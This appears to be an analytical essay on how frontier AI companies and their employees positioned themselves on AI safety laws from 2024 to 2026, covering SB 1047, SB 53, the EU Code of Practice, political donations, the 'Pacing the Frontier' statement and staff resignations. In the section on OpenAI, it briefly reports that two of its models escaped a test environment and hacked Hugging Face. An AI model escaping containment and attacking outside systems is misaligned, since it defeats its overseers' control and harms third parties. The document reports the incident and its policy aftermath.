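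A preference for federal law is reasonable in itself, but in 2024 OpenAI opposed binding rules in California without supporting comparable ones in Congress. Kwon listed three federal bills the company had endorsed: one to support the government's AI Safety Institute, one to widen researchers' access to computing, and one to fund AI education. As he described them, none would have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model.

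According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, a state assembly committee listed Google as opposed to SB 1047 unless amended, although Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, had signed the extinction statement. Google's management and lobbyists answer to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, not to Hassabis. An AI laboratory's views may therefore count for less when it belongs to a much larger company that earns its money elsewhere.

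### Musk, xAI and the European Code

Musk's support for SB 1047 looks like the best example of fear overriding commercial interest. On 26 August 2024 he posted that California should probably pass the bill, citing the "risk to the public" (Fortune, 2024). *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California’s AI bill* (2024) notes that the bill would have covered his own company, xAI. Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, nine years before he founded xAI, so he did not invent the concern to suit the company.

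Musk had other motives for supporting the bill, though. In 2024 xAI was a year old and trying to catch up with OpenAI, which he had co-founded and was by then suing. A bill that slowed every developer would have hurt the leaders more than a newcomer still raising money. He also gave his support in a personal post, which is much weaker evidence of xAI's position than an official letter with a lawyer's account of which duties the company would accept would have been.

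The EU's Code of Practice gave xAI a chance to act on Musk's view. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to sign the whole Code in the summer of 2025, although Google warned that European rules could slow AI development there. That July, xAI said it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. It considered the rest of the Code harmful to innovation and singled out the copyright provisions as excessive.

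The company accepted the chapter about catastrophic risk and rejected the ones about copyright and transparency, which is roughly what one would expect if it feared catastrophe and disliked other regulation. Commercial interest could also explain this choice, since a company that trains models on enormous amounts of text has a reason to avoid new copyright duties. Accepting the safety chapter was less of a concession than it seems, because the AI Act's safety duties apply even to companies that didn't sign.

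Meta declined to sign any part of the Code that same month. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the AI Act required. Meta and xAI are useful to compare because both have released model weights and have close ties to a large social network, but their leaders differ on extinction risk. xAI, whose leader is worried about it, accepted the safety chapter that Meta's sceptical leaders refused.

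A company that signs a chapter has only promised to follow it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes a Google DeepMind employee who doubted that companies would slow down unless forced to, and who asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" This is a competitor's opinion, but it suggests that Musk's warnings have earned xAI little trust among its rivals' staff.

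### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has changed its position more than the other four companies have. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that creating an agency to license AI was his "number one" recommendation, according to *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* (GigaLaw). He signed the extinction statement the same month. In May 2025, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) points out that another party was in power by then.

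Altman's warnings had also become milder. In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us", but in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* he predicted that living through the arrival of very advanced AI would feel "impressive but manageable". If both statements were sincere, his fear and his support for licensing fell together, as they should if belief drives a company's position. But a chief executive who had turned against licensing for political reasons would also want to sound calmer, and we cannot tell from Altman's public statements whether his fear or his support for licensing changed first.

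In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom. The letter did not name the bill, but it proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU Code or agreed to safety testing with a federal agency. OpenAI had already agreed to such testing and had announced that it would sign the Code, so under the proposal a new state law would have required almost nothing more of it. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web.

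OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026. The company wanted the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models, but "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint*. The plan would also have overridden state laws on the same risks. That month, Altman urged Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval and pay for more testing instead, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

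Anthropic published its plan eight days after OpenAI's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls Anthropic's proposed government veto, which could block a release or reverse one, a "sharply different answer". Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also wanted state laws to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's proposal. The two companies sell similar products to many of the same customers and compete for the same engineers, so it is hard to attribute this difference to their business.

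OpenAI changed its position again after two of its models escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. SB 53 had not required the company to disclose the attack. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for similar behaviour. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four more California bills. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously supported some of these bills, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities.

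OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds after seeing the danger at first hand, which would suggest that belief affects whether companies support regulation. But as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the hack had also embarrassed the company, and asking for stricter rules is a good way to reassure regulators and investors. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, noted in the Guardian that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before.

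OpenAI came round to supporting SB 53 only after Governor Newsom had signed it, and it endorsed the four later bills only after the legislature had passed them. A company gives up little by endorsing a bill that late, and the endorsement has little effect, although Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign the four later bills. Nathan Calvin, who has followed the company's dealings with SB 53, called its claim to support the law "a little funny".

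Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the leaders of the three most prominent laboratories, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and preferred national rules to a patchwork of state ones. They disagreed about who should have final authority. Amodei wanted a federal agency to have it from the start. Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries and use access to models and markets to make them comply. Hassabis proposed a body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, whose reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become compulsory.

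According to Fortune (2026), Altman and Musk both called Hassabis's plan thoughtful. David Sacks, who has generally opposed anything resembling a licence for AI, also saw merit in it and preferred it to direct government regulation. His approval suggests that companies could support the plan without being very afraid of AI. Support for a government veto is a better test of that fear, because it means giving up control over the product.

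In the summer of 2026, Anthropic faced something like such a veto when the White House raised a security weakness in the company's newest models, Fable and Mythos, and imposed export controls that forced them offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic complied but argued that the weakness did not justify a broad recall, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*. The episode suggests that even a company that asks for such a power may contest its use, though it can consistently want a veto with fixed tests and safeguards and object to an improvised one.

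### Does the business model explain the positions?

If commercial interest determines what companies say about safety laws, companies that sell similar products should take similar positions. A dispute over open-weight models in July 2026 tested this prediction. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so these models compete directly with the closed models that companies charge people to use. The dispute began when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

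More than two hundred companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). They argued that open weights spread the benefits of AI, prevent a few providers from controlling it, and let more people find and fix flaws. They accepted that a developer cannot control a model after releasing its weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they did not think this justified a ban. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

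Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei replied three days later in a company statement that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he said, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign would take years. He wanted governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

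OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend after publication, although both, like Anthropic, sell mostly closed models. This suggests that protecting a closed-model business, the motive critics attributed to Anthropic, was not its only reason for staying away. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says the other companies' decision left Anthropic "alone in defending the business model all three companies still depend on".

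Google is a weak comparison because it can earn money by renting out computers on which customers run other people's models. OpenAI is a better one because it depends on selling access to its own models almost as heavily as Anthropic does. However, more of OpenAI's customers are consumers, who are less likely than businesses to install a free model themselves. That difference might explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all.

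Amodei's demands can still look self-interested. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, where a developer trains its model on a rival model's output. Both measures would hold back Chinese competitors. Compulsory tests would also be harder for open models to pass, because users can remove their safeguards. But Amodei rejected a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, which would have done the most to protect Anthropic's sales. He said a ban would do nothing about the dangers he feared, since terrorists and hostile governments are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

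His stance also had drawbacks. By then the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Axios describes strained relations with developers, policymakers and partners. But a reputation for caution helps to sell AI to banks and hospitals, and Axios credits the same stubbornness with helping Anthropic establish its lead. Supporting safety laws may hurt a company in Washington and still help its business elsewhere.

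The business model explains Meta's position better. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, objected that SB 1047 would place "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. A company that gives its models away has good reason to fear liability for what other people do with them. Meta's leaders were also the most sceptical about extinction. Either fact would lead us to expect opposition, so we can't tell from Meta's case which one mattered.

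### Company size

Large companies can hire lawyers and testers more easily than small ones. OpenAI told Newsom in 2025 that large firms can absorb the costs of compliance while "early-stage teams often cannot". But ease of compliance does not seem to explain support for SB 1047. The two most favourable responses came from Anthropic and from Musk at xAI, the two youngest and smallest of the five companies at the time, and not from Google or Meta, which could have complied more easily.

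Size is better at explaining changes within a company. Anthropic and OpenAI both grew rapidly between 2024 and 2026, and both asked for stricter rules over that period. By May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and a month later it proposed giving the government a veto over releases. But AI also became more dangerous during those years, so a company responding only to the danger would have asked for stricter rules too. Anthropic also wrote its first favourable letter well before it became so large.

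### Regulatory capture

During the fight over SB 1047, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator presented the bill as a scheme by market leaders to use regulation to keep out competitors. Suppose a law costs every developer $5 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01 per cent for one earning $50 billion. The larger company may gain more from the burden on its rivals than it spends on complying. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry.

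Transformer rejects the idea that SB 1047 was a plot by the largest technology companies, since none of them had publicly supported the bill and many opposed it. IBM was fully opposed, Google wanted amendments and Meta had concerns. OpenAI's letter opposing the bill followed in August. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group launched by IBM and Meta, urged Newsom to veto it. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Hayden Field, 2025) reports that a year later the group spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements against New York's RAISE Act.

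The bill would also have been a weak barrier to startups, since its thresholds would have largely exempted smaller developers, as Amodei noted at the time. Startups could still have suffered if Meta had responded by no longer releasing models for others to build on. But Meta lobbied against the bill, which makes it hard to see that harm as part of a plan by the industry's leaders.

The capture argument was more plausible by 2026, when the leading companies were asking for regulation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53 would push costs onto "smaller upstarts", though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary. But companies that wanted to burden small rivals would ask for a lower revenue threshold in SB 53. The existing threshold exempts most upstarts from the law's heavier duties, and Lehane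 wrote in September that the strictest rules should apply to a handful of well-funded laboratories and not to startups.

Large companies can also shape a law to suit themselves by keeping it mild. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals have failed, while more modest ones that match companies' existing practices have become law. A company gives up little by endorsing such a law. Anthropic praised SB 53 partly because the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and other frontier companies already followed.

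Anthropic argued in its defence that without a legal minimum, competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes and tell the public less. A law requiring what companies already do would then prevent a decline, even if it brought no immediate improvement. This is a good argument for the law, but a company that only wanted mild regulation could make it too. Amodei's later request for a federal veto is harder to explain as a preference for mild regulation, since a veto would go well beyond what Anthropic's rivals were doing.

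### How much can five companies prove?

The overall pattern is weak. Leaders at four of the five companies had warned of extinction, and the two companies that responded favourably to SB 1047 in its final month, Anthropic and (through Musk) xAI, were both among those four. But six of the ten possible pairs of companies include only members of that group, so this result would occur by chance 60 per cent of the time if leaders' beliefs had no effect. If Google counts as unworried because Pichai runs it, the figure is 30 per cent.

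Five companies are too few for even a perfect pattern to be convincing. If all four worried companies had supported the bill and only Meta had opposed it, a match that close would still happen by chance one time in five. However the five companies are split into two groups, that chance is at least one in ten, and researchers usually look for one in twenty or less. Including SB 53 and the RAISE Act does not add independent cases, because the same few people decided Anthropic's positions on all three laws.

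The five companies are not independent of one another either. Musk co-founded OpenAI, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and each company watches what the others say before it commits. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is more informative than any count, because the two are alike in so many ways. Anthropic accepted binding rules earlier, endorsed SB 53 while its outcome was still undecided, and was willing to give the government a veto. These differences could reflect internal culture, but they could equally reflect differences between Amodei and Altman. Executives wrote or signed all these letters, so we can't tell from them whether staff influenced the contents.

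## What happens when staff and management disagree about regulation?

On 9 September 2024, staff at several companies publicly supported SB 1047, which their employers opposed. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill about three weeks later, and none of those companies is known to have changed its position. Dissenting staff came closest to success in 2026, when OpenAI stopped supporting an Illinois bill that had disappointed the company's employees, though the company may have had other reasons.

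### The letter for SB 1047

Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counts 113 signatories, all current or former staff of leading AI companies. Only 37 then worked for a company that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Most of the others were not defying an employer, because they had already left or worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had told Newsom in August that the bill was probably worth having.

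Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reports that the signatories called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Their examples of severe risks were biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so someone who thought extinction very unlikely could still have signed. Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, also signed. His signature makes Elon Musk's support for the bill look more considered than a personal post would suggest, since he evidently thought the bill's duties were acceptable for the company.

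The staff letter was a poor test of whether employees can change a company's position. OpenAI had sent its own letter opposing the bill less than three weeks earlier, and reversing itself so soon would have been embarrassing. The legislature had also already passed the bill, so the decision was Newsom's, and signatories could try to persuade him without first winning over their own management. He vetoed the bill despite their letter.

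A company like OpenAI can also easily ignore fifteen people, but we can't infer that everyone else agreed with management. Until a public outcry that year, OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Some staff may have supported the bill but thought it safer to keep quiet.

### Political money at OpenAI

The next dispute was about $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna donated to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates). *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that the group spent about $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress.

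Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which OpenAI had supported in December 2025, so money from OpenAI's president was helping to defeat a politician whose law the company said it favoured. Leading the Future denies that it wants to prevent all regulation, and says it supports federal rules but opposes policies that would stifle innovation.

One OpenAI employee told the news site Transformer that staff had complained to the global affairs team about the company's links to Leading the Future and about some of the company's own policy decisions. Transformer's article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May 2026 at which staff pressed Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs, to explain the relationship. On 1 June, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which said that the company had never given money to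 a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

Some employees were pleased. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the statement and said he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, noted that they could now show it to congressional staff.

Transformer considered the statement incomplete because it left out that Lehane had advised on setting up the group. A month earlier, the head of an affiliated organisation had also named OpenAI in a text message as one of its four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company provided any money. The statement shows that staff could make management explain itself in public, but the Brockmans did not withdraw their donation.

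The Illinois bill is better evidence of influence because OpenAI changed its position on a law. OpenAI had supported the bill, which would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the weeks after employees expressed disappointment, the company dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315.

The timing is consistent with staff having persuaded management, but the company also had a strategic reason to change sides. Lehane wanted similar laws in several states to become the model for a federal one, a plan he called "reverse federalism", and OpenAI suggested that SB 315 could serve that purpose alongside the laws of New York and California. The organisation affiliated with Leading the Future also endorsed SB 315 soon afterwards. Its staff had no reason to please OpenAI's researchers, so both groups may have been responding to the same political pressures. Records of what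 OpenAI's policy team was planning before the May meeting would help to settle the question, but none are public.

### Where employees sent their own money

By July, seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour stricter safety rules. Its founders set it up partly to counter Leading the Future. One of the seven employees, the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000. He said four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

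Wolfe gave $5,000. His donation does not seem to appear in the filings for the period up to 30 June, so he probably made it after the company issued the statement he had welcomed. If so, the statement reassured him about OpenAI without making him less worried about the group.

The employees gave less than 1 per cent of what the Brockmans had given, and by the end of June Leading the Future had raised about a hundred times as much as Guardrails Alliance. However, other groups that favoured regulation spent over $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him, and he still narrowly lost.

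Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, compared federal filings for AI company employees from January 2025 to June 2026. At Anthropic, staff and the chief executive gave to the same side. The table combines Mission Local's figures with Fearn's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts by senior leaders | Dario Amodei: $1 million to Public First, which backs candidates who support AI safety rules | Greg and Anna Brockman: $25 million to Leading the Future |
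| Largest staff gifts to groups favouring regulation | Five people: $2.2 million to Public First; one person: $790,000 to Dream NYC, which backed Bores | Seven people: over $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance; one person: $200,000 to Dream NYC |
| Staff gifts directly to Bores | 45 people: $254,000 | 16 people: $86,000 |
| Staff gifts directly to Scott Wiener, author of SB 1047 | 34 people: about $200,000 | 17 people: $93,000 |

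Anthropic is the smaller company, so the gap is wider per employee than in total. Based on the July 2026 LinkedIn headcounts quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, about 0.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff gave to Bores, compared with 0.15 per cent of OpenAI's. Anthropic staff were about five times as likely to donate, but the average gift was around $5,500 at both companies. The higher rate could reflect stronger beliefs about regulation, more money to spare, or a workplace where colleagues and the chief executive were donating too.

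Donations are more convincing evidence of a belief than survey answers because they cost the donor money, but they show the views of very few people. One software engineer at Google DeepMind gave $250,000 of the roughly $320,000 that employees there donated to federal races. More than 99 per cent of staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI gave Bores nothing, and most people give nothing to politicians, whatever they think of them.

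The match between Amodei's donations and his employees' also doesn't show that either influenced the other, since people who share his views have good reason to apply to his company. OpenAI is a more informative case because its staff don't seem to have simply adopted their leaders' politics. Mission Local found no employees who matched Brockman's giving to Leading the Future.

### Pacing the Frontier

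On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

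The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to check that everyone complied. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not endorse a bill, propose a limit or mention extinction. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of them and said they did not want a pause, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

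Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, so it was hardly a revolt against management. On 4 June, almost eight weeks earlier, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and Amodei and several other co-founders signed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The term "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter she later wrote with her colleagues Korbak and Balesni. An employee's idea may therefore have become company policy, but management shared the idea by July.

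Meta was the exception. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zuckerberg also called tight control of AI an abandonment of "our values".

*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), lists 1,134 signatories as of the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. The next table shows the early signatures as a share of LinkedIn headcounts from the same day.

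| Employer | Early signatories | Headcount, 28 July 2026 | Share who signed | Management's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% | Endorsed; chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% | Endorsed; helped shape the wording |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% | No official endorsement reported |
| Meta | 62 | No comparable figure | — | Chief executive criticised rivals' "doom" |

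These rates are rough. The Google signatories include people who work outside DeepMind, so DeepMind's rate is lower than the table shows. Meta's headcount would be of little use because most of its employees work on social networks and advertising. Thezvi also thinks the organisers focused on senior people, of whom far more than 4 per cent signed.

An employer's approval affects who signs as well as who agrees, so the gap in signing rates doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are three times as worried as OpenAI's. Suppose that 20 per cent of staff at both companies agree with the statement. If half of them sign at the company whose chief executive has signed, and a sixth sign at the other, the rates would be 10 and 3.3 per cent, close to the real figures, without any difference in opinion. At Meta, signing meant publicly going against the chief executive's mood, if not an explicit company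 policy. A signature from Meta may therefore be stronger evidence of the signatory's convictions than one from Anthropic.

The July security incident makes the comparison harder still, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only a week before publication. The news probably alarmed staff everywhere, so some of the signatures may reflect that alarm more than any lasting feature of a company's culture. It could have raised OpenAI's rate, because employees there knew most about what had gone wrong, or lowered it, because some may have been reluctant to add to their company's troubles. Nobody collected comparable signatures before the incident.

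Not signing is also weak evidence of disagreement. The following month, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's employees answered the company's poll about AI's future in four days, well over twice the share who had signed the statement by the day it came out. Some of those who didn't sign may not have heard of the statement in time, or may have disliked signing things in public.

### Why they signed

Seventy of the early signatories added comments, all in a personal capacity. By a rough count, 30 mentioned competition between companies or countries, or the need for them to coordinate. Only about six explicitly mentioned humanity's survival or people losing control over their future.

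One of those few, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Another, Swante Scholz of Google, worried that his own company was adding to a race that made existential risks much more likely.

Several people based their concern on what they had seen at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models did more of the work every month and that he did not know where this would stop. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, had written his own code a year earlier but now instructed a model that ran his experiments. An anonymous colleague wrote that politicians still suspected the capabilities were marketing, while people inside the companies argued about whether AI would advance itself beyond their control in two years or four.

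Others signed despite serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought slowing AI down could do more harm than good, but wanted any attempt to be properly planned. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. At OpenAI, Joseph Krisciunas described his endorsement as conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted governments with such powerful technology, while Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead. Their colleague Micah Carroll, by contrast, thought an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be necessary.

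Some signatories would therefore take opposite positions on a real bill. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic was one of the few who explicitly asked for binding regulation. Carroll would presumably welcome a law that let the government halt training, and Krisciunas would presumably be alarmed by it, although both signed the same sentence about developing tools. Signatories who commented are probably more opinionated than the thousand or so who gave no reason, but the views of that second group probably vary at least as much.

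Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, thought the statement was "softpedaling" because phrases such as "emerging risks" let the public think of today's security problems while signatories privately meant the end of humanity. Thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it, because a more explicit statement would have won fewer signatures and perhaps no company endorsements. Both are probably right, since the vague wording gained management's support but committed management to very little.

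Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was less charitable: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories argued that no company can safely slow down while its rivals carry on. But that argument suits management well, because employees who accept it will direct their demands at Washington and have less reason to ask their own company to change.

The White House Accord that the companies signed two months later covers monitoring and auditing but not the pace of development. Management kept discussing pacing with staff, however. In October, Altman took OpenAI's employees through three pacing proposals the industry had considered, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. He may have been responding to their concerns, or seeking their support for a policy he already favoured.

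### Leaving in protest

Jacob Coxon was among the Anthropic employees who signed. Six weeks later he resigned, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was "acting responsibly". He urged other researchers to consider whether to put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

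David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. He had led the writing of the safety reports for twelve product launches, and in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October he argued that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, as The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports. Robinson wrote that OpenAI's method of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing with the systems' capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

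Others left for various reasons. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", but did not say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate its users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in July over a Pentagon contract.

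None of these people is reported to have resigned over a company's position on a particular law. Their departures show that some staff strongly disapproved of how their companies behaved, but we can learn little from them about disagreement over regulation. Turner's case is the closest to such a disagreement, because he also gave money to Wiener's campaign for Congress, partly out of concern that companies had no legal duty to tell the federal government about security incidents.

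On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio argued for leaving in an appeal to researchers at frontier AI companies. He wrote that their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged "real reasons" to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded that tries to build AI that is safe by design, and he told readers that it needed people like them. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Bengio therefore has an interest in the outcome, but his appeal is also more practical because researchers who leave have somewhere to continue their work. Benton similarly left Anthropic's safety team for METR, which evaluates AI companies from outside.

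The main objection to Bengio's appeal is that departures remove the people who press for caution. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 would object to a reckless release or a bad policy position. If half of those 200 leave, and only 5 per cent of their replacements would also object, the company is left with 105 objectors. It still has 1,000 researchers but has lost almost half of its internal opposition, which may make people there more comfortable acting recklessly.

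People concerned about AI risk have argued for years about whether to do safety work at frontier companies. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that joining such a company even to do safety work misunderstands its incentives, because its main product is research that brings dangerous AI closer. In another forum discussion, *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?*, a commenter wrote that safety research at large companies is not obviously ceremonial, and that some safety researchers should have access to what those companies are doing.

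Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much influence cautious staff have while they stay. If management ignores them, leaving doesn't make the company any less cautious, and it at least deprives the company of their labour. If they can occasionally delay a dangerous model, leaving could be a serious mistake. Staff with rare skills can achieve more by either staying or leaving, because a company can easily ignore both the objections and the departure of an engineer it can replace in a week.

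Coxon described colleagues who stayed out of something like fatalism, believing that the race would happen anyway and that they could only make their own part of it as safe as possible. The objection to leaving doesn't apply very well to them, because they have largely stopped pressing for caution. Others clearly haven't. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said while continuing to lead safety teams at Anthropic. Their agreement made it harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee, so his resignation probably had more effect because they stayed.

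Five days after Coxon's announcement, Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. The resignation may have contributed, but METR had published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack about two weeks earlier, which would have been enough reason by itself.

### Where staff influence comes from

The researchers who build frontier models are hard to replace. Zhao Li of New York University, who studies corporate political activity, told Mission Local that people at OpenAI and Anthropic have "quite a bit of power in the labor market". They can risk annoying their employer because other companies want to hire them, and some are rich enough to fund the company's political opponents.

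A chief scientist who threatens to leave can worry management far more than a recruiter or a junior engineer can. Staff can also use this threat more easily to influence research than lobbying, which a different department handles. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that the company's "communications and lobbying wings" had gained increasing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AI, according to Fortune (2024). If he is right, influence was running from lobbying to research, the opposite of what researchers would need to shape policy.

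Staff also have credibility with outsiders. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, said that the donors to Guardrails Alliance were the people with the best view of current risks. Legislators and journalists who would discount a campaigner's warning may listen to the same warning from someone who trains the models. But staff can use this credibility only if they feel able to speak, and Revanur took the donations as a sign that OpenAI's employees did.

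Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni believed that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

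Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. But the three firings could discourage other employees whether or not the company had good reasons for them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that conduct that had been normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal, and that their former colleagues had to guess what was allowed. Employees who have to guess will probably avoid anything that might get them fired. Robinson, who resigned at about the same time, told Simon that the culture at OpenAI was broken (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

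There are also fewer active dissenters than the list of protests suggests, because many of the same people took part in several. Jan Leike signed the SB 1047 letter and *Pacing the Frontier*, and gave money to Public First. At least five other named donors to groups favouring regulation also signed *Pacing the Frontier*: Joseph and Daniel Ziegler at Anthropic, Wolfe and Julie Steele at OpenAI, and Kate Woolverton at Google. A manager who sees the same few dozen names each time may reasonably conclude that most employees are content, or at least quiet.

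Staff seem most likely to change a company's position when its leaders already partly agree with them. *Pacing the Frontier* won endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders were already talking about slowing down. Meta's chief scientist signed it, but Zuckerberg still attacked the idea. Timing may also matter. The SB 1047 letter appeared after the companies had committed themselves in writing, whereas OpenAI's employees raised the Illinois bill in internal discussions, where the company could change its mind without appearing to give in to a public campaign.

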